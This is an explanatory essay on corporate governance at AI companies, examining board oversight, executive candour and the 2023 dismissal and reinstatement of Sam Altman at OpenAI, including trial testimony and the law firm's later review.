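# Founder trustworthiness and the governance of AI companies

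## What a chief executive owes a board, and why honesty matters to oversight

Corporate governance is the set of rules and institutions that determine who runs a company, for whose benefit, and who can overrule them. Most of its case law concerns money. It matters to AI policy because a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, build the most capable AI systems, and their chief executives make decisions that affect many people besides shareholders, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release. Founders lead all four companies. Directors, trustees, judges and public officials are responsible for keeping those founders in check, and nearly all of them rely on the founders and their staff for facts.

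A board's dependence on its chief executive's honesty became public in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned to the job within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

### Who governs a company, and for whom

Shareholders own an ordinary corporation's stock, but only the board of directors, the group that legally governs the company, has the authority to manage its business, as the law textbook on Open Casebook explains. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* sets out the same arrangement, which matters because so many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Shareholders elect the directors, and whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually remove any director, with or without a reason. The directors choose the officers, meaning the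 chief executive and other senior managers, and can dismiss them. A founder who is chief executive and also holds most of the votes can therefore usually remove the directors who have the power to dismiss the chief executive.

An organization's legal form affects whom its directors serve and who can sue them. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, and stockholders can sue. A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors serve the purpose in its charter, and the state attorney general, who supervises charities, is mainly responsible for enforcing that purpose. Some nonprofits have members who vote much as stockholders do. In a nonprofit without members, the board usually fills its own vacancies, and no outsider can vote to remove a director.

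A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires anyone suing over this balance to own, alone or with others, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. For an unlisted company worth $500 billion (an illustrative figure), 2% means $10 billion of stock. Members of the public who own no shares cannot bring this claim. They also may not learn how directors struck the balance, because the Delaware Code lets a PBC report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

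OpenAI combines two of these forms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the business, which is a PBC.

### Care, loyalty and candour

Directors and officers owe the organisation fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to make informed decisions, but courts enforce it leniently. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflicting interest, acted in good faith and were not grossly negligent. A company's charter may even free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

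Loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of one's own. A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence, or appear to influence, a decision made for the organisation. Conflicts are legal and common, and the usual remedy is recusal, or stepping out of the decision. When a company does business with one of its own directors or officers (a related-party transaction), Delaware law protects the deal from challenge if directors with no stake in it approve it after learning the material facts, if shareholders with no stake approve it in an informed vote, or if it is fair to the company. Both kinds of approval require someone to disclose the facts first.

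A chief executive therefore owes the board candour, which means giving directors the facts they need, including facts they did not know to ask for. Delaware's courts describe an "unremitting obligation" on directors to deal candidly with one another. *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) applies that phrase to John Haley, a chief executive.

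Haley's case shows the problem clearly, though it has nothing to do with AI. He was chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting firm, and led its merger talks with a rival, Willis. The facts here come largely from a complaint by shareholders who sued him, as recounted in the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, available on Justia. The board set up a special committee for the merger, then disbanded it after deciding that the full board could work just as efficiently. The directors knew Haley might head the merged company and excused him from some of their discussions, but he stayed for the last meeting and voted. Shareholders disliked the terms, and while their approval was in doubt, a large Willis investor showed Haley a pay proposal with long-term stock awards worth over $140 million in three years at the merged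 company, compared with about $24 million in his last three years at Towers Watson. He did not tell the board. He then renegotiated the special dividend for Towers Watson shareholders from $4.87 a share to $10, which was enough to win the vote.

The shareholders argued that the proposal gave Haley a reason to ask for no more than the vote required. Haley moved to dismiss the suit, and a lower court agreed with him that no reasonable director would have found the proposal significant. In 2020 the Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back, without finding him liable. The directors had managed another conflict imperfectly, but they could not manage this one because they didn't know about it. The law firm Pillsbury advised boards to ask about conflicts rather than wait for people to disclose them. That is sound advice, but boards must still rely on the answer of the person with the conflict.

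### Why a part-time board can miss what it is not told

Most directors have other jobs and see the company a few times a year, through papers that management has prepared. Under the Delaware Code, directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers are "fully protected" if those reports prove wrong. The State of Delaware adds that directors should read such material critically. Critical reading catches bad reasoning and figures that don't add up, but it is much less useful for finding a fact that none of the papers mention. A board can therefore do everything the law requires and still not know what is happening at the company.

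How much a chief executive's omission harms oversight depends on who controls the board's other sources of information. Suppose three sources might reveal the omission: the finance chief, an outside auditor, and a senior engineer who sometimes talks to directors. If each reveals it half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. But if the chief executive chooses what the auditor sees and who gets to talk to directors, the sources tend to fail together. In the worst case they amount to a single source, and the board misses the omission half the time. Adding more sources under the same control would not help, but adding one independent source that also reveals the omission half the time would cut the chance of missing it to one in four.

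### Four conditions for a working check

A check on a chief executive requires information, legal authority, independence, and the ability to make decisions hold. Any one of these can be missing even when the other three seem sound.

A board needs a way to get information that management cannot quietly block. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board but has no seat on the board of OpenAI's business. Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement with California's attorney general therefore gives him "full observation rights" at the business board's meetings and access to the information it receives on AI safety decisions. This is an improvement, but if management withholds a fact from the business's directors, Kolter will not receive it either.

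Legal authority is the power to give an order, such as a dismissal or a veto, that others must obey, so a panel that can only advise doesn't have it. The SSC does have legal authority. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Independence means that overseers have no personal stake in what they decide. An independent director has no job at the company and no tie to its management that could sway their judgment. Friendship and gratitude for the appointment are harder to check than pay and shareholdings. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that because many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

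A board may have the authority to make a decision but lack the capacity to make it hold, and the two are easy to confuse on paper. Eldon Klaassen held nearly all the common stock of Allegro Development, a Delaware company, and with it a majority of the votes. When the board replaced him as chief executive, he signed a document removing two directors and filling three seats, then sued to establish that he was still in charge (Laster, 2013, *Klaassen v. Allegro*). The directors maintained that his dismissal was valid and his document was not. Whatever the merits, a board in that position has to win a lawsuit before its decision has much effect. A dismissal can also be undone without shareholder votes, as at OpenAI in 2023, when a staff revolt and pressure from investors reversed one in four days.

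### Character and structure

In an Axios interview in April 2026, Altman called it "incredibly important" that the people building AI be trustworthy and of high integrity, but said nobody should have to trust a single person to get every decision right. *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer* (2026), a hostile article in The Western Journal, quotes the interview at length. By September he was asking for more trust. He told a San Francisco conference that the world had to trust the companies to act rightly, and that they would slow down or stop if they could not put safety first, according to 444's *Az OpenAI vezetője szerint igazuk van azoknak, akik félnek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2026), a Hungarian report drawing on the BBC. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further at the same event, saying that no new laws are needed and that a company leader who loses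 confidence in a product should decide not to release it. Self-regulation of that kind requires unusually honest leaders, because nobody else has the power to act when one of them is wrong or is hiding something.

In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, holds that a leader's honesty matters. He considers Altman untrustworthy and does not want him deciding alone whether to release a model that could enable a biological weapon. He suggests outside review.

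Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On The Verge's podcast in November 2026, she said that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, the situation is already pretty bad, so she favours different structures and the involvement of more people with more perspectives. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports her remarks in Spanish. Asked whether she would vote the same way again, she answered "of course". Her argument does not depend on what anyone thinks of Altman, because even a founder of perfect integrity can be mistaken, change, or leave the job to somebody else.

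But structure also depends on honesty. Toner said in 2024 that the four directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, which she called "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, publicly defended Altman. They answered Toner's complaint that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter by saying that the underlying model had been out for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen the product's success (The Decoder).

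The earlier arithmetic partly supports both camps. A chief executive who volunteers the awkward fact nine times in ten leaves it hidden one time in ten, slightly less often than the three independent sources do on their own. If the board has both, and they are independent of each other, the fact stays hidden one time in eighty. But a board cannot observe the nine-in-ten figure, because it estimates a leader's honesty from the facts that came out, which exclude whatever the leader successfully omitted. That seems the strongest reason to build sources outside the chief executive's control, even when everybody trusts the chief executive.

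Investors and directors often judge leaders by results. During the Towers Watson merger, Deutsche Bank analysts wrote that "we trust CEO John Haley due to his track record of great deals", although the market thought this deal was a poor one for his shareholders. A track record is hard to fake for long, so it is useful evidence. But investors and directors can learn little from it about what a leader has left out, and less about the risk of rare disasters, because the record looks perfect until the first one happens. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, proposes a stricter standard in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026): the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". External verification is difficult because companies are "not required to make very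 much public", as Aprill told Stokel-Walker.

Overseers need to be trustworthy as well. Anthropic gives a trust of five financially disinterested people the power to appoint most of its directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees. Such a structure still relies on trust but spreads it over more people. If they are independent of one another, oversight fails only when several of them fail at once.

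### Kinds of evidence

Disputes about a leader's honesty rest on evidence of very uneven quality. Documents from the time, such as emails, minutes and contracts, are the best evidence because nobody wrote them with the later dispute in mind. But somebody still selects them, and the selection can be one-sided even if every document is authentic. Ilya Sutskever, then an OpenAI director, assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to make the case against Altman, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* discusses at length.

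Haley testified in a related case that he understood he could earn upwards of $165 million under the pay proposal. His testimony is considerably stronger evidence than the figures in his opponents' complaint, because a witness under oath can be cross-examined and penalized for lying. A complaint contains allegations, which a judge assumes are true only to decide whether the suit may proceed.

Toner gave her account of the board from memory and under her own name. Readers know who is speaking and what stake she has, and the people she criticises can answer, as Taylor and Summers did. But memories change over time, and she was a party to the dispute.

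Anonymous press accounts are the weakest kind of evidence, because readers cannot judge the source's motives and often cannot tell whether the source was present. The New Yorker cites "people on the call" who say that when the board pressed Altman after his dismissal to admit a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Altman neither recalls nor denies saying it. The same investigation describes Altman denying that a written provision existed, and Dario Amodei, then his colleague and now the head of Anthropic, reading it aloud to him. Mowshowitz first wrote that Altman "doesn't remember this", then corrected himself to say that Altman claims not to remember it.

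## OpenAI's dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power over its chief executive than most boards do. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business, and the nonprofit's directors had final authority over both. Investors owned stakes in the business but could not vote for directors. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion (Fortune, 2023), had no board seat. The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning.

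Six people sat on the board that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. McCauley had joined in 2018, believing that the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to a trial report in The Mendocino Voice (2026).

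Three more directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in the year. With nine directors, removing Altman would have taken five votes, but with six it took four. In a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering the removal for at least a year and was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". A partial copy circulates online as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

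### The case the directors built

Most of the public evidence about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against Altman, Brockman and the company. Witnesses testified under oath, some in court in May 2026 and some in recorded depositions. Several had stakes in the outcome. Musk's company, xAI, competes with OpenAI, and so do the companies that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, have since founded. But Sutskever also still held a stake in OpenAI, which he estimated at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had a lot to lose by damaging the company, which makes his evidence against Altman more credible than it would be if he were only a competitor.

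Before the vote, the independent directors asked Sutskever to put his complaints in writing. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether Sutskever had screenshots. Sutskever sent the three directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

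Accounts differ on the memo's length and how Sutskever prepared it. The New Yorker describes about seventy pages of material, whereas Sutskever confirmed under oath that the memo was 52 pages. Both figures could be right if the seventy pages include his separate memo criticising Brockman, but this is an inference. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. His deposition suggests a less methodical process, in which he thought about removing Altman for a year or more and collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them.

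Most or all of those screenshots came from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, spent much of her time at the deposition establishing how little of the material Sutskever had checked. For a passage on why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, Sutskever relied on Murati's account of what Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, had told her. He did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo discussed. "It didn't occur to me", he said. In the memo he had suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but he did not know whether they had talked to any of them. He told Eddy that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

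Murati supplied most of the documents behind the directors' conclusion, but she did not support that conclusion, or at least not when they needed her support. She told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at intellectual work in general), according to reporting by Karen Hao that Fortune (2025) cites. The New York Times reported that the directors relied partly on her criticism, as Fortune (2024) recounts, and Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". In recorded testimony, she said that Altman told different people opposite things, created "chaos" and was at times deceptive with her. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) adds that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and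 had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

Toner and McCauley had their own evidence from years of working with Altman as directors. McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" caused by his behaviour and to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board took so long to act because Altman had an innocuous explanation for each incident (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the trial she described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Such a pattern is hard to prove, since a friendly listener can excuse any one incident, but it is also hard to rebut, since a good answer about one incident doesn't explain the others.

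Altman testified on 12 May 2026. He refused to concede that the directors had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. He said he was not aware of what Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified about his honesty, but did not agree with it. "I was not trying to deceive the board", he said. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so", according to DW. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) attributes the phrase to a former director's testimony.

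Altman denied that he intended to deceive the board. The directors' stated reason for dismissing him was that he had not been consistently candid. Both could be true, because a chief executive can fail to give a board the facts it needs without intending to deceive it. Toner's stronger charge, that he was in some cases "outright lying to the board", contradicts Altman's account.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and Toner's paper

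Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said in 2024 that the board had learned of it on Twitter. But she testified that she first heard of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to a Business Insider report that Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes. Different directors may well have found out in different ways. Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". She now works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

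These accounts are all recollections, many of them from people in dispute with Altman, but they agree on the main point, that management had not told the board about the launch beforehand. Taylor and Summers argued in defence that nobody could have foreseen the product's success. This would explain why the launch might have seemed too minor to mention, but it does not contradict the accounts. The explanation is plausible for an ordinary software company, but less convincing for an organisation whose directors were supposed to oversee how it released AI to the public.

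The allegation about safety approvals is better supported. It concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, and OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman incorrectly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). Sutskever's memo included screenshots about the episode, so the allegation is supported by documents from the time as well as sworn testimony, although Murati supplied both.

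Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. He told Eddy that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had been for or against that. He realised in hindsight that he had only thought he knew. The gap is embarrassing, but Altman could still have misreported a lawyer's advice, whether or not the review later took place. A larger difficulty is that Altman allegedly made the statement to Murati, an executive, whereas the board dismissed him for a lack of candour with the board. Toner has separately said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The evidence for this is her word, against Altman's general denial that he tried to deceive them.

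At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk's side that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely claimed that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he had to assume that their version of the facts, which went further than Murati's, was true. But his reasoning also applies to Murati's narrower charge, because a board that hears about safety only through management cannot tell a harmless false assurance from a dangerous one.

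Altman has more support on Toner's paper than on any other example. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to AI safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Toner says that Altman was furious and lied to other directors to get her off the board, while they were already discussing whether to dismiss him. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about her interview. Sutskever had no reason to help Altman, yet he called the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman therefore had legitimate grounds to raise the matter. It is still disputed whether he misrepresented things to the other directors while doing so, and the evidence that he did is Toner's recollection.

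Other parts of the memo offer weaker evidence. As an example of lying, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's conditions, which were that Amodei run all of OpenAI's research and that Brockman be fired. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair and believed Altman should have refused them outright. A chief executive who hates saying no to anybody would leave much the same evidence as one who deceives people on purpose. The difference may not matter much for oversight, since a board can't rely on either, but it matters a good deal to whether it is fair to call someone a liar. Toner also complained that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, which raises a separate question about conflicts of interest.

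### What The New Yorker added

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the New Yorker investigation that drew on these memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that they described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" and said some directors took it as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. According to Tech Brew, their larger argument was that OpenAI had abandoned its founding commitment to safety as it grew.

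The most important addition was a second set of documents, more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei made while he worked at OpenAI, where he led safety work. He left in 2020 and is now chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He wrote the notes years before the dismissal, so he could not have written them to justify it. They also provide a source independent of Murati, which the 2023 memo badly needed. But Amodei took part in the quarrels he recorded, as his demands about Brockman show, and his company gains if customers and investors lose faith in Altman.

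Amodei's notes also end too early to settle the specific charges. He left OpenAI two years before ChatGPT came out and nearly three years before Toner published her paper, so his notes cannot show what Altman told the board in 2022 or 2023, though they can support the claim that people complained of similar behaviour over a long period.

### From Friday to Wednesday

At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman. They had told him on a video call minutes earlier. They also removed Brockman from the board. He and Pachocki resigned from the company within hours. Murati became interim chief executive.

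The board's only public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", and the directors gave no example. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had received almost no notice of the dismissal.

By Saturday the directors were already discussing Altman's return. The New Yorker reported that Altman was working from his house with Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, and Chris Lehane, a communications consultant. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Several investors wanted him back. They and the staff had money at risk because Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of existing shares,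 including employees', that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. In principle she had a point, since the directors of a nonprofit serve its purpose rather than its survival. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

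That weekend the directors also considered merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He said the proposal came on Saturday, or possibly Sunday. He joined a call on which Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began, because of the obstacles. Drew covers the same testimony in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. According to press reports in 2023, Dario Amodei turned the proposal down.

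On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were reportedly pushing for a new board, and Murati planned to rehire Altman. At some point while he was out, Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. "Sam this is very bad", she replied. The directors did not reinstate him. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, after two other people had reportedly turned down executive posts. Dozens of employees announced that they were leaving.

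On Monday Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The same day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He told the court that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

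The two sides reached terms overnight on 21–22 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also rejoined the company, but neither regained his board seat at first. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined, with Taylor as chairman. Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. The share sale went ahead.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

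The people who forced the board to reverse Altman's dismissal had not seen Sutskever's memo, so its weak evidence does not directly explain the reversal. Sutskever had failed to check much of the memo, but he showed it to nobody at OpenAI outside the board, except probably Murati, and the staff had only one line of explanation. The weak evidence may have mattered indirectly. If the directors had confirmed a few charges with Kwon, Yoon and others, they could have published them, or at least shown them to Microsoft. They could hardly publish Murati's screenshots without exposing her, and by then she was running the company and asking them to explain their decision.

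Poor preparation explains more. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", a surprising misjudgement for someone who worked with them every day. The directors had no committed successor and no case to present publicly, and they had not won over their largest investor. They kept their plans secret because they thought Altman would obstruct them if he found out, but they could still have hired outside lawyers to check the memo before the vote. Although each interview by the lawyers would have raised the risk of a leak, a leak would probably have done less harm than the five days that followed.

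Many employees probably signed the staff letter out of loyalty to Altman, but signing did not require trusting him. Sutskever signed, and Murati worked for Altman's return despite what she later said about his honesty. Both feared that the company would collapse. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She is not a neutral judge of the letter, since it demanded her resignation, but people who see their colleagues sign may hesitate to refuse.

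Employees could have signed the letter out of financial interest as well as loyalty. Anyone who held shares stood to lose money if the company fell apart, and Thrive's purchase had set a price for those shares. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that he had not worried about his own equity on the Saturday after the dismissal, but Sutskever's lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. One could try to separate the two motives by checking whether employees with the most to lose were more likely to sign than those with the least, but only 25 of 770 people did not sign, which leaves too few non-signers for a useful comparison.

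Investors could not vote the directors out, and Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft sought clarity from the board and tried to stabilise OpenAI while making contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, maintains that Nadella was instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Microsoft hardly needed to make demands, because once it was ready to employ whoever left, the staff could carry out their threat to leave together at little risk to their careers. The directors then had to choose between reinstating Altman and governing a company with almost no staff.

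The board's silence and Microsoft's offer together seem to best explain why employees signed the letter. The board had given them no reason to accept a large loss, and they could move to Microsoft if the directors held firm. Loyalty and equity also made signing easier. A better-documented case against Altman might have divided the staff, though nobody can know whether it would have divided them enough to change the outcome.

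### The four conditions at OpenAI

OpenAI's board clearly met only one of the conditions, legal authority. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, the bylaws allowed it, and he got his job back without having to show that the vote was invalid. The board's legal position was stronger than that of Allegro's board, which had to defend its decision in court against a chief executive who held a majority of the votes.

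If Toner and McCauley are right about what Altman withheld, the board lacked information long before it voted to remove him. Sutskever and Murati gave the directors some of that information without going through Altman. But most of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, so the two were barely independent sources, and the directors did not find a third to check their accounts against.

The directors' independence is harder to judge. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley did not work at OpenAI, but Sutskever did, and Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role the month before. Toner had just been in a dispute with Altman over her board seat. Eddy also raised Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy in the deposition. Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation with ties to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of this association. None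 of this shows that anyone voted for an improper reason, but it made the talk of a coup easier to believe, and the merger discussions would have made it easier still.

The board failed mainly in enforcing its decision. It could choose the chief executive, but OpenAI depended on researchers who could leave and on a partner that was ready to hire them. Toner and McCauley concluded in a 2024 article for The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their experience supports that conclusion, though a properly prepared board would have been a fairer test.

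Altman's terms also affected the independence of the next directors. He testified that he would return only if the old board was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the court that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Taylor and Summers took charge of the investigation Altman had agreed to and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out.

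## The law firm's review of the dismissal

When a chief executive's conduct is in dispute, a board can hire an outside law firm to investigate. Companies call this an independent inquiry, but it is less independent than a court because the company pays the firm and the directors who hired it decide what to do with its findings.

### How a board commissions an inquiry

A board usually begins by forming a special committee of directors who took no part in the events and have no stake in the outcome. The committee picks the firm and sets the scope of the review in an engagement letter, which companies seldom publish. The scope matters because a firm hired to examine how directors reached a decision can do that job well without establishing whether the chief executive lied to them.

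The lawyers read documents, interview people and report to the committee, in writing or orally. They cannot force anybody to talk, and witnesses do not testify under oath. Current employees have good reason to cooperate, since a company can discipline those who refuse, but former employees can decline.

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers confidential. In a company's inquiry the privilege normally belongs to the company, so the directors, rather than the witnesses, choose whether to release the interviews. They have decent reasons not to. People may speak more freely in private, and a written report can help anyone who later sues the company, so some firms brief the committee orally and write no report.

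Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. An email that Altman sent in 2023 did not become privileged because a lawyer read it in 2024. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the dismissal (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*).

### WilmerHale's mandate

OpenAI's committee, made up of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, interviewed several leading firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Taylor announced the choice in an update that OpenAI (2023) published on 8 December. Both lawyers were senior partners in the firm's New York office, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. The "debacle" was a controversy over WilmerHale's coaching of two university presidents before a congressional hearing. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at Carlton Fields, told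 Bloomberg Law that the OpenAI inquiry "feels more like a showpiece", meant to restore the confidence of investors and employees. He was an outsider speaking before the results came out, so this is only an impression, but OpenAI certainly needed to restore confidence.

Taylor and Summers, who received the findings, had joined the board after the dismissal, so neither was judging his own conduct. However, they owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding against him would have reopened a crisis that had nearly emptied the company. They therefore had a strong interest in a finding in his favor, even if they had no personal stake, but this does not show that they steered WilmerHale.

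The committee made its recommendation to the full board, which had only one other voting member, Adam D'Angelo, and a non-voting observer from Microsoft. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman in November, but in March he was on the board that Taylor said unanimously backed Altman. The findings may have changed D'Angelo's mind, or he may have decided that OpenAI could not survive a second dismissal, whatever the findings were.

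In its announcement of 8 March 2024, OpenAI said the law firm's mandate was to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the former board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They evaluated the management and governance issues that people had raised with the former board, and others that the lawyers identified themselves.

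The review's stated scope extended beyond the five days of the crisis, but OpenAI did not name the issues or the witnesses. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the lawyers interviewed Jason Kwon, who could have confirmed or denied Murati's account of the GPT-4 Turbo safety approval.

### The published findings

The committee published a summary only a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a "loss of trust" between the former board and Altman. According to the summary, the directors did not act out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of their development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The list omits what Altman had told the board, which was the subject of the directors' complaint, though it is long enough to read like a general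 clearance.

The finding on safety is also narrower than it looks. Toner has said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Lawyers could reasonably treat that complaint as a matter of trust, since it concerns a false assurance rather than a dangerous product. But directors of a nonprofit devoted to safe AI would presumably object to a false assurance because it might hide safety problems, so trust and safety are hard to separate here.

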